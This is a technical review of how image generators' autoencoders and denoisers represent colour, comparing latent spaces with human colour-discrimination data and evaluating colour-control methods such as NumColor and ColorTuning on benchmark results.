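The best encoder, AIM-v2, reached only about 0.22. AIM-v2 learned from images paired with text, but other encoders trained with language ranked near the bottom. Encoders that learned from unlabelled images generally did best, and the VAE did poorly, with noisy and fragmented regions. VGG16, an old image classifier, did about as well as much larger recent networks. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not produce human-like thresholds.

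These scores are lower than chance. A random choice of 250 colours out of 500 would include about 125 from inside the ellipse. The two regions would then share 125 colours and cover 375 between them, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 means the best encoder picked only about 90 of the 250 colours inside the ellipse.

Poor colour geometry could hardly produce a score this low. If the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, a network that treats all directions in CIELAB alike would score about 0.86, because its region would be a circle. Even a network that responded only to the direction in which people are least sensitive would score about 0.5. To score below 0.33, an encoder must systematically rank inner colours as less similar to the reference than outer ones.

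The paper does not discuss this problem or link to any code, so the cause is unknown. The colours may in fact have been spread evenly over the circle, in which case an ellipse twice as long as it is wide would contain only an eighth of them. A random choice of that many colours would score about 0.07, so 0.22 would be well above chance and the ranking of the encoders would stand. Alternatively, the calculation may have selected the least similar colours by mistake, which would reverse the ranking. Nothing in the paper favours either explanation, so neither the scores nor the ranking is strong evidence.

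The design has another limitation that matters for a VAE. The score measures only the shape of the network's region, because that region always contains 250 colours and the circle grows with the ellipse. An encoder would therefore score no lower if a just-visible colour difference covered ten times as much distance in its learned space among greens as among blues.

Cosine similarity is also an odd choice when colours lie along straight directions, because it ignores how far a code is from zero. In the approximate SDXL matrix given earlier, a code of all zeros decodes to (150, 140, 130), a warm mid-grey. A dull colour and a vivid one in the same direction from this grey would therefore count as almost identical, although straight-line distance would separate them.

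Some of the test colours may be impossible to display on a screen. If the constant lightness is L* = 50, a colour with the hue of screen cyan can reach a chroma of only about 31, and one with the hue of screen yellow about 57, so neither hue can reach chroma levels of 60 and 80. The simplest conversion to sRGB clips such colours to the nearest permitted values, which can turn several test colours into the same one.

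A conference abstract, *The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, reports more favourable results for other networks, though these were not generators either. People tend to notice a change of hue more easily than a change of chroma, and networks trained on object recognition or on matching pictures to text showed a similar asymmetry. The researchers estimated the networks' thresholds with linear probes, which are small readouts trained on a network's internal activity. A probe can amplify a direction that the network represents only weakly, so it shows which differences a later stage could detect but doesn't measure how far apart the network's codes for the colours are.

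### Measured thresholds instead of a formula

Ehab and colleagues took their ellipses from the CIEDE2000 formula, which summarises older and rather sparse data. Newer measurements would make a better standard. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for efficiently measuring how well people discriminate colours.

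*An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (2026) is even more useful here because Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues measured differences directly in stored sRGB values, the numbers that an encoder receives. Eight observers saw a disc inside a ring and changed the disc's colour until it looked clearly different from the ring's. They repeated this for 35 reference colours, going both ways along each of seven orientations in colour space. The researchers then fitted an ellipsoid around each reference colour.

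These ellipsoids allow a precise test of the nearly linear reading. They grow along the grey axis and vary with hue. This variation is smooth and, apart from an overall scale factor for each person, highly consistent between observers. A single affine map could turn all the ellipsoids into equal spheres, and so let an encoder match people perfectly, only if they had the same size, shape and orientation throughout the RGB cube. An encoder would therefore need a nonlinear map to match people closely.

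It is not known how large these errors are for a real VAE, but measuring them would be fairly easy. Researchers could encode colours on the surface of each ellipsoid and measure the straight-line distance from each code to the code of the reference colour. In a perceptually uniform code, all these distances would be equal.

Koenderink and colleagues measured clear differences, about ten times as large as the smallest visible ones, so their ellipsoids are not strictly thresholds. They also kept the reference colours between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, which leaves out the most vivid screen colours, including the pure green of the opening example.

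Their comparison with CIEDE2000 is also relevant to the overlap score. The formula agrees well with the measured ellipsoids on how overall size varies but differs systematically on shape. The score used by Ehab and colleagues depends only on shape, so it relies on the part of the formula that fits the new measurements less well.

### Similarity across the whole range

Global comparisons usually start from a table of differences between every pair of colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. For the human standard, 426 people with normal colour vision rated pairs from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different).

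Kawakita and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task in words, with each colour written as a HEX code. Both are language models rather than image generators, and the experiment examined only their answers, not their internal representations. For comparison, they also calculated the difference between each pair of colours using CIEDE2000 and straight-line distance in RGB.

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between two such tables. A high correlation may show only that both tables separate reds from blues, without agreeing on the order of the shades within each group. Kawakita and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They removed the colour labels from both tables and asked a computer to match the 93 colours using only the pattern of distances. The method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the matching Γ that minimises

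Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is the difference between colours i and j in one table, D′_kl is the difference between colours k and l in the other, and Γ_ik is the weight with which colour i is matched to colour k. The sum is small if colours that are far apart in one table are matched with colours that are equally far apart in the other. Such searches easily get stuck in a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran this one 500 times with different settings and starting points, and kept the best result. Only then did they restore the labels and count how many colours had been matched with themselves.

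| Compared with people with normal colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Straight-line distance in RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 got 85 of the 93 colours right, while CIEDE2000 got four, although its correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's. Chance would give about one correct colour, or 1%. A version of GPT-4 that saw colour patches did only slightly worse than the one that read HEX codes.

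GPT-4 used the same scale from 0 to 7 as the people did, with similar verbal labels, whereas CIEDE2000, the international standard, did not. The match depends on the sizes of the differences, not just their order, so GPT-4's closer match does not show that it captures human colour vision better than the standard does. CIEDE2000 was also designed for small differences, and most pairs in a set of 93 widely spread colours are far apart. If people use up most of their scale on moderate differences and then give nearly everything else a 6 or a 7, a formula whose values keep increasing will fit badly even when it puts the pairs in roughly the right order.

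Matching without labels can also fail because of symmetry. If colours formed an evenly spaced ring, turning or mirroring the ring would leave every distance unchanged, so a computer could not identify the correct position from the distances. It can do so only if the spacing is irregular. A low matching rate can therefore mean that two tables share a general layout but not the irregularities that fix its orientation.

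The matching test is currently too strict to show whether a VAE's latent space is closer to RGB or to CIEDE2000, since both fail it. The correlations are more informative. A latent space that copied RGB without stretching it should reach about 0.60 on these colours, and one that reproduced CIEDE2000 about 0.71. A stretched copy of RGB could score above or below 0.60. The human ratings are public, so anyone could encode 93 uniform-colour images and calculate the correlation for an actual VAE.

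Ehab and colleagues report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 image networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours, and that only the CLIP models matched the fine structure of those judgements. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions and does not generate images, but several generators use its text encoder to process prompts.

In earlier work, networks trained on images alone also judged colour similarity very differently from people in an online survey, both for controlled images and for photographs. A hand-designed model based on wavelets predicted people's answers better than any of the networks. Only one network captured some aspects of human colour perception, and it was trained for style transfer, which repaints a picture in the manner of another.

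The successes of CLIP and GPT-4 suggest that language contributes to the match, which is plausible because people's ratings may partly reflect the names they give to colours. But language isn't enough, since GPT-3.5 also learned from text and matched only 11 of 93 colours. If language is necessary, a generator's VAE is unlikely to pass the test, because it is trained without text. The denoiser does learn from text, so it could in principle acquire a more human-like arrangement of colours than the VAE.

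### Large differences are less than the sum of small ones

Colour scientists have not settled how to measure large colour differences as people see them. In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that people see a large difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences along the path between the two colours, an effect known as diminishing returns. This contradicts the long-held assumption that the difference between two colours equals the length of the shortest path between them.

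The original experiment used only greys, so it was unclear whether the effect was specific to lightness. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, a 2025 companion study by Stark, Turton and Bujack, tested one path from green to pink and another from blue to orange. Online participants showed the same effect on both paths.

This rules out an exact match between the differences people see and straight-line distances in an affine copy of RGB, where the greys lie on a straight line. Suppose grey B lies halfway between greys A and C, one unit from each. Then A and C are exactly two units apart, but people would see the difference between them as smaller than the two steps combined. Stretching the latent space cannot change that, because an affine map keeps B at the midpoint. If a code placed the greys along a curve, its distances could match human perception more closely, because the straight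 line between the ends of a curve is shorter than the sum of the steps along it.

The mismatch may still be easy to correct. Bujack suggested that one might keep the ordinary distances and add a function that shortens the long ones, though she said her group could not yet prove this. With a square root, for example, two steps of 1 would still count as 1 each, but the whole distance of 2 would count as only 1.41. It would be fairer to apply such a curve to RGB distances, to CIEDE2000 and to the distances in a VAE before comparing them with human ratings. This might also raise CIEDE2000's matching rate, which would show how much of its failure comes from the rating scale. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture.

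People also differ from one another. Coordinates fitted to one person's similarity judgements predict that person's further judgements better than CIELAB does, and better than coordinates fitted to someone else. A network that disagrees with a table of average human ratings may therefore differ from it no more than many people do. The matching test is sensitive enough that, in the study by Kawakita and colleagues, people with colour blindness could not be aligned with people without it, although both groups organise their colours by sight.

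### Could the statistics of images and text produce a human-like arrangement?

A network might learn something like human colour similarity from the world, even without human judgements in its training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues, with colour as one example, that different networks converge on similar representations because they all learn about the same reality.

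They counted how often colours occur near each other in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and placed those that often occur together close to each other. They first divided the colours into discrete bins, so the calculation had no information about which RGB values were numerically close. For text, they put each of 20 colour words into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and used a language model's representations of them. They took each word's position in CIELAB from an experiment in which 51 people named 330 colour chips.

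Both layouts resemble CIELAB. In the image experiment, Huh and colleagues fitted the layout to CIELAB by rotating, shifting, scaling and, if necessary, mirroring it. None of these operations stretches one axis relative to another, so the comparison preserves relative distances. However, they compared the two by eye, and CIELAB looks much like an RGB cube standing on its black corner. The experiment shows that co-occurrence can produce the right general arrangement (sense 3), but it is weaker evidence about distances.

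The image result could explain how a VAE might come to resemble human colour spaces without any perceptual data. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, so the colours of one surface occur together, and an encoder trained on photographs could use this pattern. But the experiment involved counting pixels, not training a generator. A VAE also receives the RGB values themselves, which already arrange colours in a simple way, so it may not need to learn another arrangement.

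An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021), compared language models' representations of 18 colour terms with CIELAB in two ways. It correlated the two sets of pairwise similarities, and it fitted a linear map from the models' representations to CIELAB. Huh and colleagues avoided linear maps because they distort distances and easily overfit when there are only 20 colours. A language model's representation of a word has hundreds of dimensions or more, so a linear map has far more adjustable numbers than there are colours to fit.

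Likewise, for image generators, a good linear fit from a VAE's code to CIELAB would not test sense 4, because the fitted map adds any stretching the code lacks.

A later paper, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), complicates the wider hypothesis. It finds that the arrangement of colours is the same across languages but does not match CIELAB, although the match with human perception is better in a range of intermediate layers. Agreement between representations is therefore not enough to show that they match human perception. For image generators, this is a reason not to treat agreement among five VAEs as a sign that their shared arrangement matches the human one.

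Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a general explanation for agreement between networks: objects have the same attributes whichever network learns about them, and networks encode these attributes along straight directions. On this account, two networks could agree that lemons are yellow without either spacing yellows and oranges as people do.

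*Color Me Correctly* (2025) is the only work in this group that deals with image generation. It compares the distances between 11 basic colour terms in a text embedding with their distances in six colour systems, including RGB, HSV and CIELAB. The terms cluster by hue, and the method then uses CIELAB to refine the embeddings of less common colour names. This may help a generator follow a prompt, but the text encoder arranges colour words independently of how the VAE arranges colours, so the denoiser has to learn how the two relate.

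### Colour categories

People also see colours in categories. A rainbow is continuous, but people see bands, and two greens may seem more alike than a green and a blue that are just as far apart by a physical measure. If a network had such categories, its colour space would stretch distances across the borders between them.

Some networks develop colour categories. De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, studied an image classifier that had learned to name objects, not colours. They had it assign colours to a small set of reference hues, and then shifted the set. A border between colours that stays in place when the reference hues change must come from the network's own representation, and they described that representation as categorical based on the borders they found. Because this procedure had no direct equivalent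 in research on people, they also had ten observers match colours to one of seven discs in a similar task.

Whether a network develops colour categories depends on what it has learned to do. In *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, Arash Akbarinia used an odd-one-out task and found that networks trained only on images agreed substantially with people. Networks trained on both images and text accounted for the rest of the human data. Among networks trained for different visual tasks, categories appeared mainly in those trained to recognise what was in a scene or work out its three-dimensional layout.

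A VAE is trained mainly to reproduce the picture. Merging similar greens into one category would make the reconstruction worse, so there is little reason to expect colour categories in its code. The perceptual loss could introduce them, because it uses the activations of an image classifier, but this is speculation. A denoiser is more likely to have colour categories, because it learns which objects and colour words go with which colours.

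Colour categories with sharp borders are a simplification, because turquoise can be partly green and partly blue. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) therefore tests image encoders against COLIBRI, a model derived from human judgements in which a colour can belong to several categories to different degrees. Neither CIELAB nor CIEDE2000 provides these degrees of membership. A network could match the category borders people use but still get the distances within each category wrong.

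## Whether colour is stored separately from shape

A colour space describes a colour separately from the object that has it, so a lemon and a yellow wall can share one set of CIELAB coordinates. This is partly because researchers usually build colour spaces by asking observers to compare uniform patches, which have no pattern that could affect their judgement. If a latent space works the same way, a few of its coordinates should give the colour at any position, whatever edge or texture is there.

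Uniform-colour images cannot test this. Suppose that the code at one position is

z = k + A m + B p

where m is the average colour of the block of pixels, p lists how each pixel differs from that average, and A and B are matrices. In a uniform-colour image p is zero, so B has no effect. The colours form the same flat, three-dimensional slice whether patterns move the code out of that slice or along it. If patterns move it along the slice, a striped grey shirt could have the same code at some position as a plain orange one.

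### Switching channels off

Arias and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 80 synthetic grey images of simple geometric patterns, which varied in orientation and frequency (how finely they repeat). They encoded each image with Stable Diffusion's VAE, set some of the four channels to zero, decoded the result and compared it with the original. Because the images were grey, zeroing a channel that held only colour should have made little difference.

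Their main measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures x and y window by window. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, it is the product of three terms:

SSIM = [2μ_x μ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²)] × [2σ_x σ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y²)] × [σ_xy / (σ_x σ_y)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two pictures. The terms compare brightness, contrast and structure. Identical pictures score 1.

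The average score was 0.35 with all channels off and 0.49 with all of them on. The table shows how much of this gain remained in various conditions.

| Channel | This channel alone | All except this channel | Alone, low-frequency patterns | Alone, high-frequency patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 71% | 80% | 54% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% | 28% | −22% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 98% | 3% | −4% |
| 4 | 56% | 90% | 64% | 35% |

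The paper gives 4% for channel 3 alone, but the correct figure, calculated from the SSIM score beside it, is 0.5%. For high-frequency patterns, the paper sets zero at the lowest score in the list, but the table above sets it at the score with all channels off, as in the other columns. A negative value means the channel alone gave a worse picture than no channels at all.

Channel 1 matters most throughout. Channel 4 recovers more than half of the gain by itself, which is surprising because Arias and colleagues associate it with the blue–orange axis. Removing it causes a drop of only 10 percentage points, so much of what it contributes overlaps with the other channels. Channel 2 recovers very little of the gain by itself, but removing it causes a drop of about the same size. Arias and colleagues suggest that it holds the coarser parts of a shape.

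All these percentages are less impressive because even the complete code scored only 0.49, with a typical error per pixel of about 0.27 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. Either the patterns were unusually hard for this VAE or something went wrong in the processing. The row for channel 3 alone probably contains a misprint. It shows a lower mean squared error than the complete code, which is hard to believe, and its two error measures disagree, which happens in no other row.

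Channel 4 matters for shape partly because it also changes brightness. In *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise*, Khan, Reynaud and Kainz (2024) fitted their own matrix to convert the four channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to RGB. According to this matrix, raising channel 4 by one unit lowers red by 22 levels out of 255, green by 29 and blue by 83. Weighted by each primary's share of luminance, brightness falls by about 31 levels, while raising channel 1 by one unit increases it by about 33.

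Brightness is probably only part of the explanation. Combining the matrix with the principal components from the colour experiment gives a rough estimate that about half of the brightness of uniform greys comes from channel 2, a third from channel 1 and a fifth from channel 4. If the code recorded patterns simply as changes in brightness from one position to the next, channel 2 should have been the most useful channel on its own. It was one of the two least useful, so channels 1 and 4 must also hold detail that uniform greys don't reveal.

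Khan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that colour and space "seem independent" in this VAE. They encoded a colour wheel with a ring of texture in it and found no channel that specialised in the texture. Every channel had substantial weights in their matrix, so they concluded that all four contribute to colour and that the decoder mainly enlarges the picture. But if no channel is reserved for detail, the detail must share channels with colour, so their results fit a mixed code at least as well as a separated one.

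### Shifting a channel

Santamaria and colleagues also measured how large an offset they could add to a single latent channel before the shapes in the picture changed. As the offset grew, the colour difference (ΔE00) rose steadily, while a structure score stayed close to 1 at first and then dropped.

The structural score was calculated on greyscale copies at several scales, without the brightness term of SSIM, to exclude colour and brightness. If an offset makes every pixel lighter by the same amount, the mean μ changes but the standard deviation σ and the covariance σ_xy do not, so the score remains 1. The separation is imperfect because a large offset can push pixels past black or white, which flattens the contrast there, so some of the drop in the score may come from clipping. Greyscale copies also hide damage to an edge between two colours of equal brightness.

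The drop limits recolouring in practice. Santamaria and colleagues name it as the main limitation of ColorTuning, their method for colour control. When the target colour is far from the object's current colour, the large displacement also distorts the object. The researchers reduce the problem by putting the nearest colour name in the prompt. A request for a car in #7B3F00 becomes a request for a brown car, so the displacement only has to cover the remaining difference.

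A channel can pass this test at small offsets and still hold a lot of information about shape. Suppose a channel's values at two neighbouring positions are (1, 1) in a plain area and (1, −1) at an edge. Adding 0.2 to both values does not change the difference between them, so the edge is preserved. A channel can therefore carry colour in its average over a region and shape in its differences between positions, and with a linear decoder the two would not interfere. Arias and colleagues set the channel to zero, which removes both, so channel 4 can matter for shape in their experiment even if small offsets to it change only the colour.

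The small autoencoders with three latent channels are the extreme case. Their channels align closely with brightness and two opponent colour axes, which leaves no separate channel for shape, yet the decoded pictures still have recognisable content. The same three channels must therefore store both colour and shape, so clean colour axes don't show that a code keeps the two apart.

Experiments that shift colours during generation are harder to interpret. Pach and colleagues found that shifting a finished FLUX code changed little besides colour, but earlier shifts could wash out texture. Some early shifts also changed the object itself. A steak recoloured red looked raw, and a tree stump recoloured green looked mossy. These changes come mainly from the denoiser, which keeps working after the shift, so they aren't evidence that the VAE mixes colour with shape. Shifting at steps 20 to 25, with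 a cleaner outline of the object, preserved much more fine detail.

### Why a compressor would mix them

In Stable Diffusion, each position of the code represents 8 × 8 pixels with three values each, or 192 numbers. Recording the average colour takes three of the code's four channels, leaving one for the other 189 numbers, which describe the pattern within the block. Neighbouring positions help the decoder locate edges, but one channel has little room for texture, so training should favour storing some of the pattern in the channels that carry colour.

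Colour and brightness also tend to change in the same places, such as at the outline of a lemon on a dark table. Shadows are an exception, because they mostly change brightness. Recording a shared outline once takes less space than recording it twice, but how much a linear encoder could save this way depends on how well the direction of one change predicts the direction of the other. If the steps in brightness and in blue–orange have equal variance across many edges, a single number can capture 90% of the total variance when their correlation is 0.8, but only 50% when it is zero.

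In photographs, the lighter side of an edge can be either bluer or more orange than the darker side, which should keep the correlation between lightness and colour low. The foliage scenes that Ruderman and colleagues analysed fit this expectation, since nearly every component of their 3 × 3 patches was a pattern in just one colour direction. Linear correlation is therefore unlikely to cause the mixing.

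A nonlinear network could also save space by having its decoder take the position of an edge from the brightness pattern and fill in the colours on either side. Nobody appears to have checked whether these decoders do so. Pictures with edges between colours of equal brightness would be a good test, because a decoder that relies on brightness should blur or misplace those edges.

### Whether more channels help

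If colour and shape are mixed because the code lacks space, larger codes should mix them less. Setting aside three dimensions for colour leaves 13 at each position in FLUX.1 and 29 in FLUX.2. Santamaria and colleagues report mixing in VAEs with 4 to 32 channels, but they do not rank the VAEs by how much mixing they show. Larger codes may have less mixing, but no published measurement seems to show this.

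The generators tested with ColorTuning differ in too many ways besides their VAEs for its accuracy to show how well those VAEs separate colour from shape. On a small set of prompts that specify colours numerically, accuracy rose with the number of channels, from 64% with SDXL (4 channels) to 81% with Z-Image (16) and 82% with FLUX.2 (32). On the full set, however, it was 55% with SD3 and 76% with SD3.5, although both have 16 channels.

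For a better comparison, researchers could train VAEs that differ only in their number of channels, then find the largest colour change each one allows while the structural score stays above, say, 0.95. Comparing equal offsets would be misleading, because the same offset can change colour much more in one VAE than in another.

Switching off directions instead of channels would also help. In Stable Diffusion, the fourth principal component has almost no effect on uniform colours, so it could carry detail without changing them. Channel 1 makes up 65% of this component, which may be why channel 1 matters so much for shape. Channel 4 makes up only 3%, so its contribution to shape must come mostly from the three colour dimensions. Removing those three dimensions from the codes of grey patterns, and separately removing only the fourth component, would show how much information about shape each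 holds.

### Earlier findings in image classifiers

Researchers found colour and shape mixed together in image classifiers well before they looked for this in generators. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied a network trained to name objects in photographs. For each artificial neuron, they averaged the image patches that activated it most and measured how strongly the average was coloured. About 40% of the neurons in the first layer were selective for colour, and about 20% in the deeper layers. Many responded to a colour and a shape together, including one that responded to red mushrooms.

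The network's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1% when it was tested on greyscale versions of the same images. This shows that the network relies on colour, but not that it mixes colour with shape. A network that processed the two entirely separately would also do worse without colour. This network had also been trained on colour photographs, so greyscale images were unfamiliar to it.

How colour and shape are mixed depends on the layer. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) found opponent colours in the early layers and strong mixing with shape in the deeper ones, where neurons responded to such things as the wheel of a car, a face, or an object surrounded by blue sky. They compare these deeper layers to later areas of the visual cortex, which suggests that mixing colour with shape is compatible with human vision. Early layers can also mix the two. *How Convolutional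 Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) lists several studies in which early filters were selective for both space and colour.

However, classifiers have a different reason to mix colour and shape. A neuron that responds to yellow ovals helps a classifier identify lemons, whereas a VAE has to reproduce the lemon whether or not any part of the network identifies it. The findings on classifiers make mixing in a VAE less surprising, but they are weak evidence of how much mixing occurs.

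### What the colour coordinates describe

The readings of the latent space as HSL, as opponent colours and as a copy of RGB all describe the matrix A in the formula above, so they cover only where the average colour of a region lies. They don't describe how edges and textures affect the code, so even a perfect colour map could give wrong answers for a patterned patch. The linear analysis by Santamaria and colleagues does cover patterns, but it shows which patterns the encoder responds to, not whether they change the colour coordinates.

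There is some evidence that image generators do not store colour separately from shape. When Pach and colleagues used their revised formulas to read colours from finished codes, the average error per patch (ΔE00) was 12 on pictures of objects and 7 on plain walls. This gap was barely visible with the old formulas. Averaging over the whole picture should cancel random errors from texture, but it reduces the error on objects only from 12 to 10, so much of the gap may come from the objects' colours rather than their texture.

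Fine black and white stripes would give a clearer answer. Their average stored value is 0.5, but they reflect or emit half of the maximum light, which corresponds to a stored value of about 0.74, so from a distance they look like that lighter grey. If the average code of the stripes matches the code of a uniform grey at 0.5, the colour coordinates average the stored values. If it matches the grey at 0.74, they average light, as the eye does. If it lies off the grey line, the pattern has changed the coordinates that are supposed to describe only colour.

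## Whether the generating network uses the autoencoder's colour directions

The denoiser has to use the VAE's colour directions in its output, which is a change to the latent code. An apple comes out red only if the denoiser moves the code to where the VAE decodes it as red. It is harder to tell how the denoiser represents colour between the prompt and that output. It could use hue and saturation, opponent contrasts, a list of separate colours, or something that matches no colour space.

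Training does little to favour any particular VAE axes in the denoiser. The flow-matching loss is a squared distance, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, so rotating the latent space changes neither. The denoiser's first and last layers could compensate for the rotation.

Stretching the space does matter. If colours have a spread of s along some axis, the image contributes (1 − σ_t)s to the unfinished code and the noise contributes σ_t. The two are equal when

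σ_t = s / (1 + s)

For s = 1, this happens when noise makes up half of the mixture, and for s = 2, when it makes up two thirds. Generation starts from pure noise, so the denoiser can settle a colour earlier along a long axis than along a short one. In Stable Diffusion, uniform colours spread about one and a half times as far from green to magenta as from blue to orange, so the green–magenta balance might settle first. Nobody appears to have tested this.

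### Colours given as codes

Most generators can't follow a prompt that gives a colour as a HEX or RGB code. The main evidence is *GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a test with 44,464 prompts covering 108 kinds of object and more than 400 colours. The colours come from CSS3/X11, the list of 147 colour names used in web design, and ISCC-NBS, which divides colour space into named categories at three levels of detail, with 13, 29 and 267 names. The finest level has names such as "moderate purplish pink".

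To score a picture, a program outlines the object, leaves out parts such as a car's windows, and calculates one dominant colour in CIELAB. The picture passes if this colour is close enough in chroma, hue and ΔE00 (typically with a limit of 5) to the target or to one of the target's nearest neighbours in the naming system. On rendered images with known colours, this procedure was right 92% of the time for web colours and 96% for the 29 ISCC-NBS colours.

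The benchmark also tests colour names, which makes the results on codes easier to interpret. These scores are averages over the web colours and the two finer ISCC-NBS levels.

| Generator | Colour given as a name | Colour given as a code |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 34% | 9% |
| SD3 | 46% | 7% |
| SD3.5 | 50% | 9% |
| PixArt-α | 50% | 6% |
| OmniGen2 | 42% | 17% |
| BLIP3o | 41% | 28% |

FLUX.1 passes almost four times as often when the prompt names a colour as when it gives the colour's code, although the colours and the scoring are the same, so it can produce many colours that it fails to produce from a code. These failures show that the link from code to colour is weak, but they don't show that the denoiser's colours are badly organised. The results on names don't show that the colours are well organised either, since no generator passes more than half of those prompts.

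Santamaria and colleagues report lower scores on codes, 6.5% for FLUX.1 and 5.1% for SD3 on the full benchmark, because they leave out the level with 29 colours. FLUX.2 reached 41.5%, but on a smaller set of prompts. It also differs from FLUX.1 in its text encoder, its denoiser and its VAE, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

One explanation for the failure is that text encoders split colour codes into pieces. "#FF5733" may become "#", "FF", "57" and "33". *NumColor* (Butt, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) compared how colours are arranged in five text encoders and in CIELAB. Colour names matched CIELAB well, while HEX and RGB codes did about 60% worse. The pieces of a code also drew the generator's attention to unrelated parts of the picture.

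Splitting the code can't be the whole explanation, because the pieces "FF", "57" and "33" are the red, green and blue values and still contain the colour. The network also needs examples to learn what the pieces mean, and the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of images and text, contain far fewer codes than colour names. Generators can learn to follow codes to some extent, as BLIP3o and FLUX.2 have.

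It is unclear whether FLUX.1 gets any information from a colour code. The *NumColor* paper reports that FLUX.1 scores 13.8% at the coarsest level, compared with a chance level of 7.7%, or one in 13. But the averages published with the benchmark imply that 13.8% is the score for 29 colours, not 13. Neither number of colours gives the right chance level, because a picture has to come within a set distance of the target, and generators favour black, grey and brown. Scoring the same pictures against shuffled codes would give a proper baseline.

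### Replacing the code in the text encoder

NumColor also describes a way to supply the missing link. A small network finds the colour code in the prompt, and a program converts it to CIELAB. A single learned embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, then replaces the pieces of the code before the text encoder T5 processes the prompt. This lets T5 connect the colour with the object.

The embeddings come from a table of 6,707 colours, spaced 5 units apart in CIELAB. For a colour between entries, the method mixes the eight nearest embeddings, weighting each in proportion to exp(−d/2), where d is the entry's CIELAB distance from the colour. An entry 2 units away therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one 4 units away.

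Butt and colleagues trained the table on 500,000 rendered pictures of objects whose surface colour was known exactly. The denoiser, text encoders and VAE stayed frozen. Besides the usual flow-matching penalty, the training used two penalties that act on the arrangement of the table:

L_dir = 1 − cos( φ(c_i) − φ(c_j), ψ(c_i − c_j) )

L_interp = | φ((c_i + c_j)/2) − (φ(c_i) + φ(c_j))/2 |²

Here c_i and c_j are two colours in CIELAB, φ(c) is the embedding of colour c, and ψ is a linear map learned during training. L_dir is small if a step in CIELAB corresponds to a step in the matching direction among the embeddings. L_interp is small if the colour halfway between two others has an embedding halfway between theirs. Both are zero when the embeddings are an affine copy of CIELAB.

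The researchers built in the trained table's resemblance to CIELAB, so it is not a discovery about the generator. In the main experiments, they varied how the method mixes neighbouring entries but did not try the same penalties with RGB or HSL. Over short distances, CIELAB is close to a linear function of RGB, so a table based on RGB might work about as well.

NumColor raised FLUX.1's score on web colours from 5.9% to 52.0% without changing the denoiser or the VAE. Much of the difficulty with colour codes must therefore come from the text input, and the denoiser can produce a much wider range of colours than its response to codes suggests.

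The same table also worked in SD3, SD3.5 and two PixArt generators, where scores on web colours rose from 4–6% to 39–47%. All of these use T5, but they don't share a VAE, and the PixArt generators use codes with 4 channels instead of 16. The same embedding can therefore lead to quite different positions in their latent spaces. This suggests that the text side doesn't use the VAE's colour coordinates and that each denoiser learns to translate the embeddings into the coordinates of its own VAE. It probably helped the transfer that the table started from T5's embeddings of colour names, which these generators could already use.

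### Steering the latent code

ColorTuning, the method by Santamaria and colleagues, bypasses the text instead. It measures the colour that an object is about to have and moves the latent code to correct it. The preparation starts from the colour changes described earlier, which the researchers measured by shifting one latent channel at a time on seven reference objects. They divide each change in L*, a* and b* by the size of the offset, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix S. Its singular value decomposition is

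S = U Σ Vᵀ

To see how this gives colour directions, suppose that the decoder is linear and that S has one row per channel. A displacement d of the latent code then changes the colour by Sᵀd. If d is the first column of U, the colour changes by σ₁v₁, where σ₁ is the first singular value and v₁ is the first column of V. The three columns of U therefore move the colour in three perpendicular directions in CIELAB. (The published matrix has a separate row for each size of offset, whereas the steering needs one number per channel. The paper leaves the conversion unexplained.)

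The effect of a displacement depends on the starting colour, so the researchers trained a small network to predict how far to move along each of the three directions to get from the present colour to the desired one. To collect training data, they generated pictures from prompts with colour names, first without a displacement and then with various displacements, and measured the object's colour each time.

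To generate a new picture, the method replaces the code in the prompt with the nearest of the 29 ISCC-NBS colour names. Partway through generation, it decodes an estimate of the finished picture, outlines the object and measures its average colour. The small network then calculates the displacement, and the method adds it inside the outline at each remaining step. With FLUX.1, this starts halfway through the 28 steps.

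| Method, with FLUX.1 | Web colours (CSS3/X11) | 267 ISCC-NBS colours |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| NumColor | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| ColorTuning | 81.2% | 43.2% |

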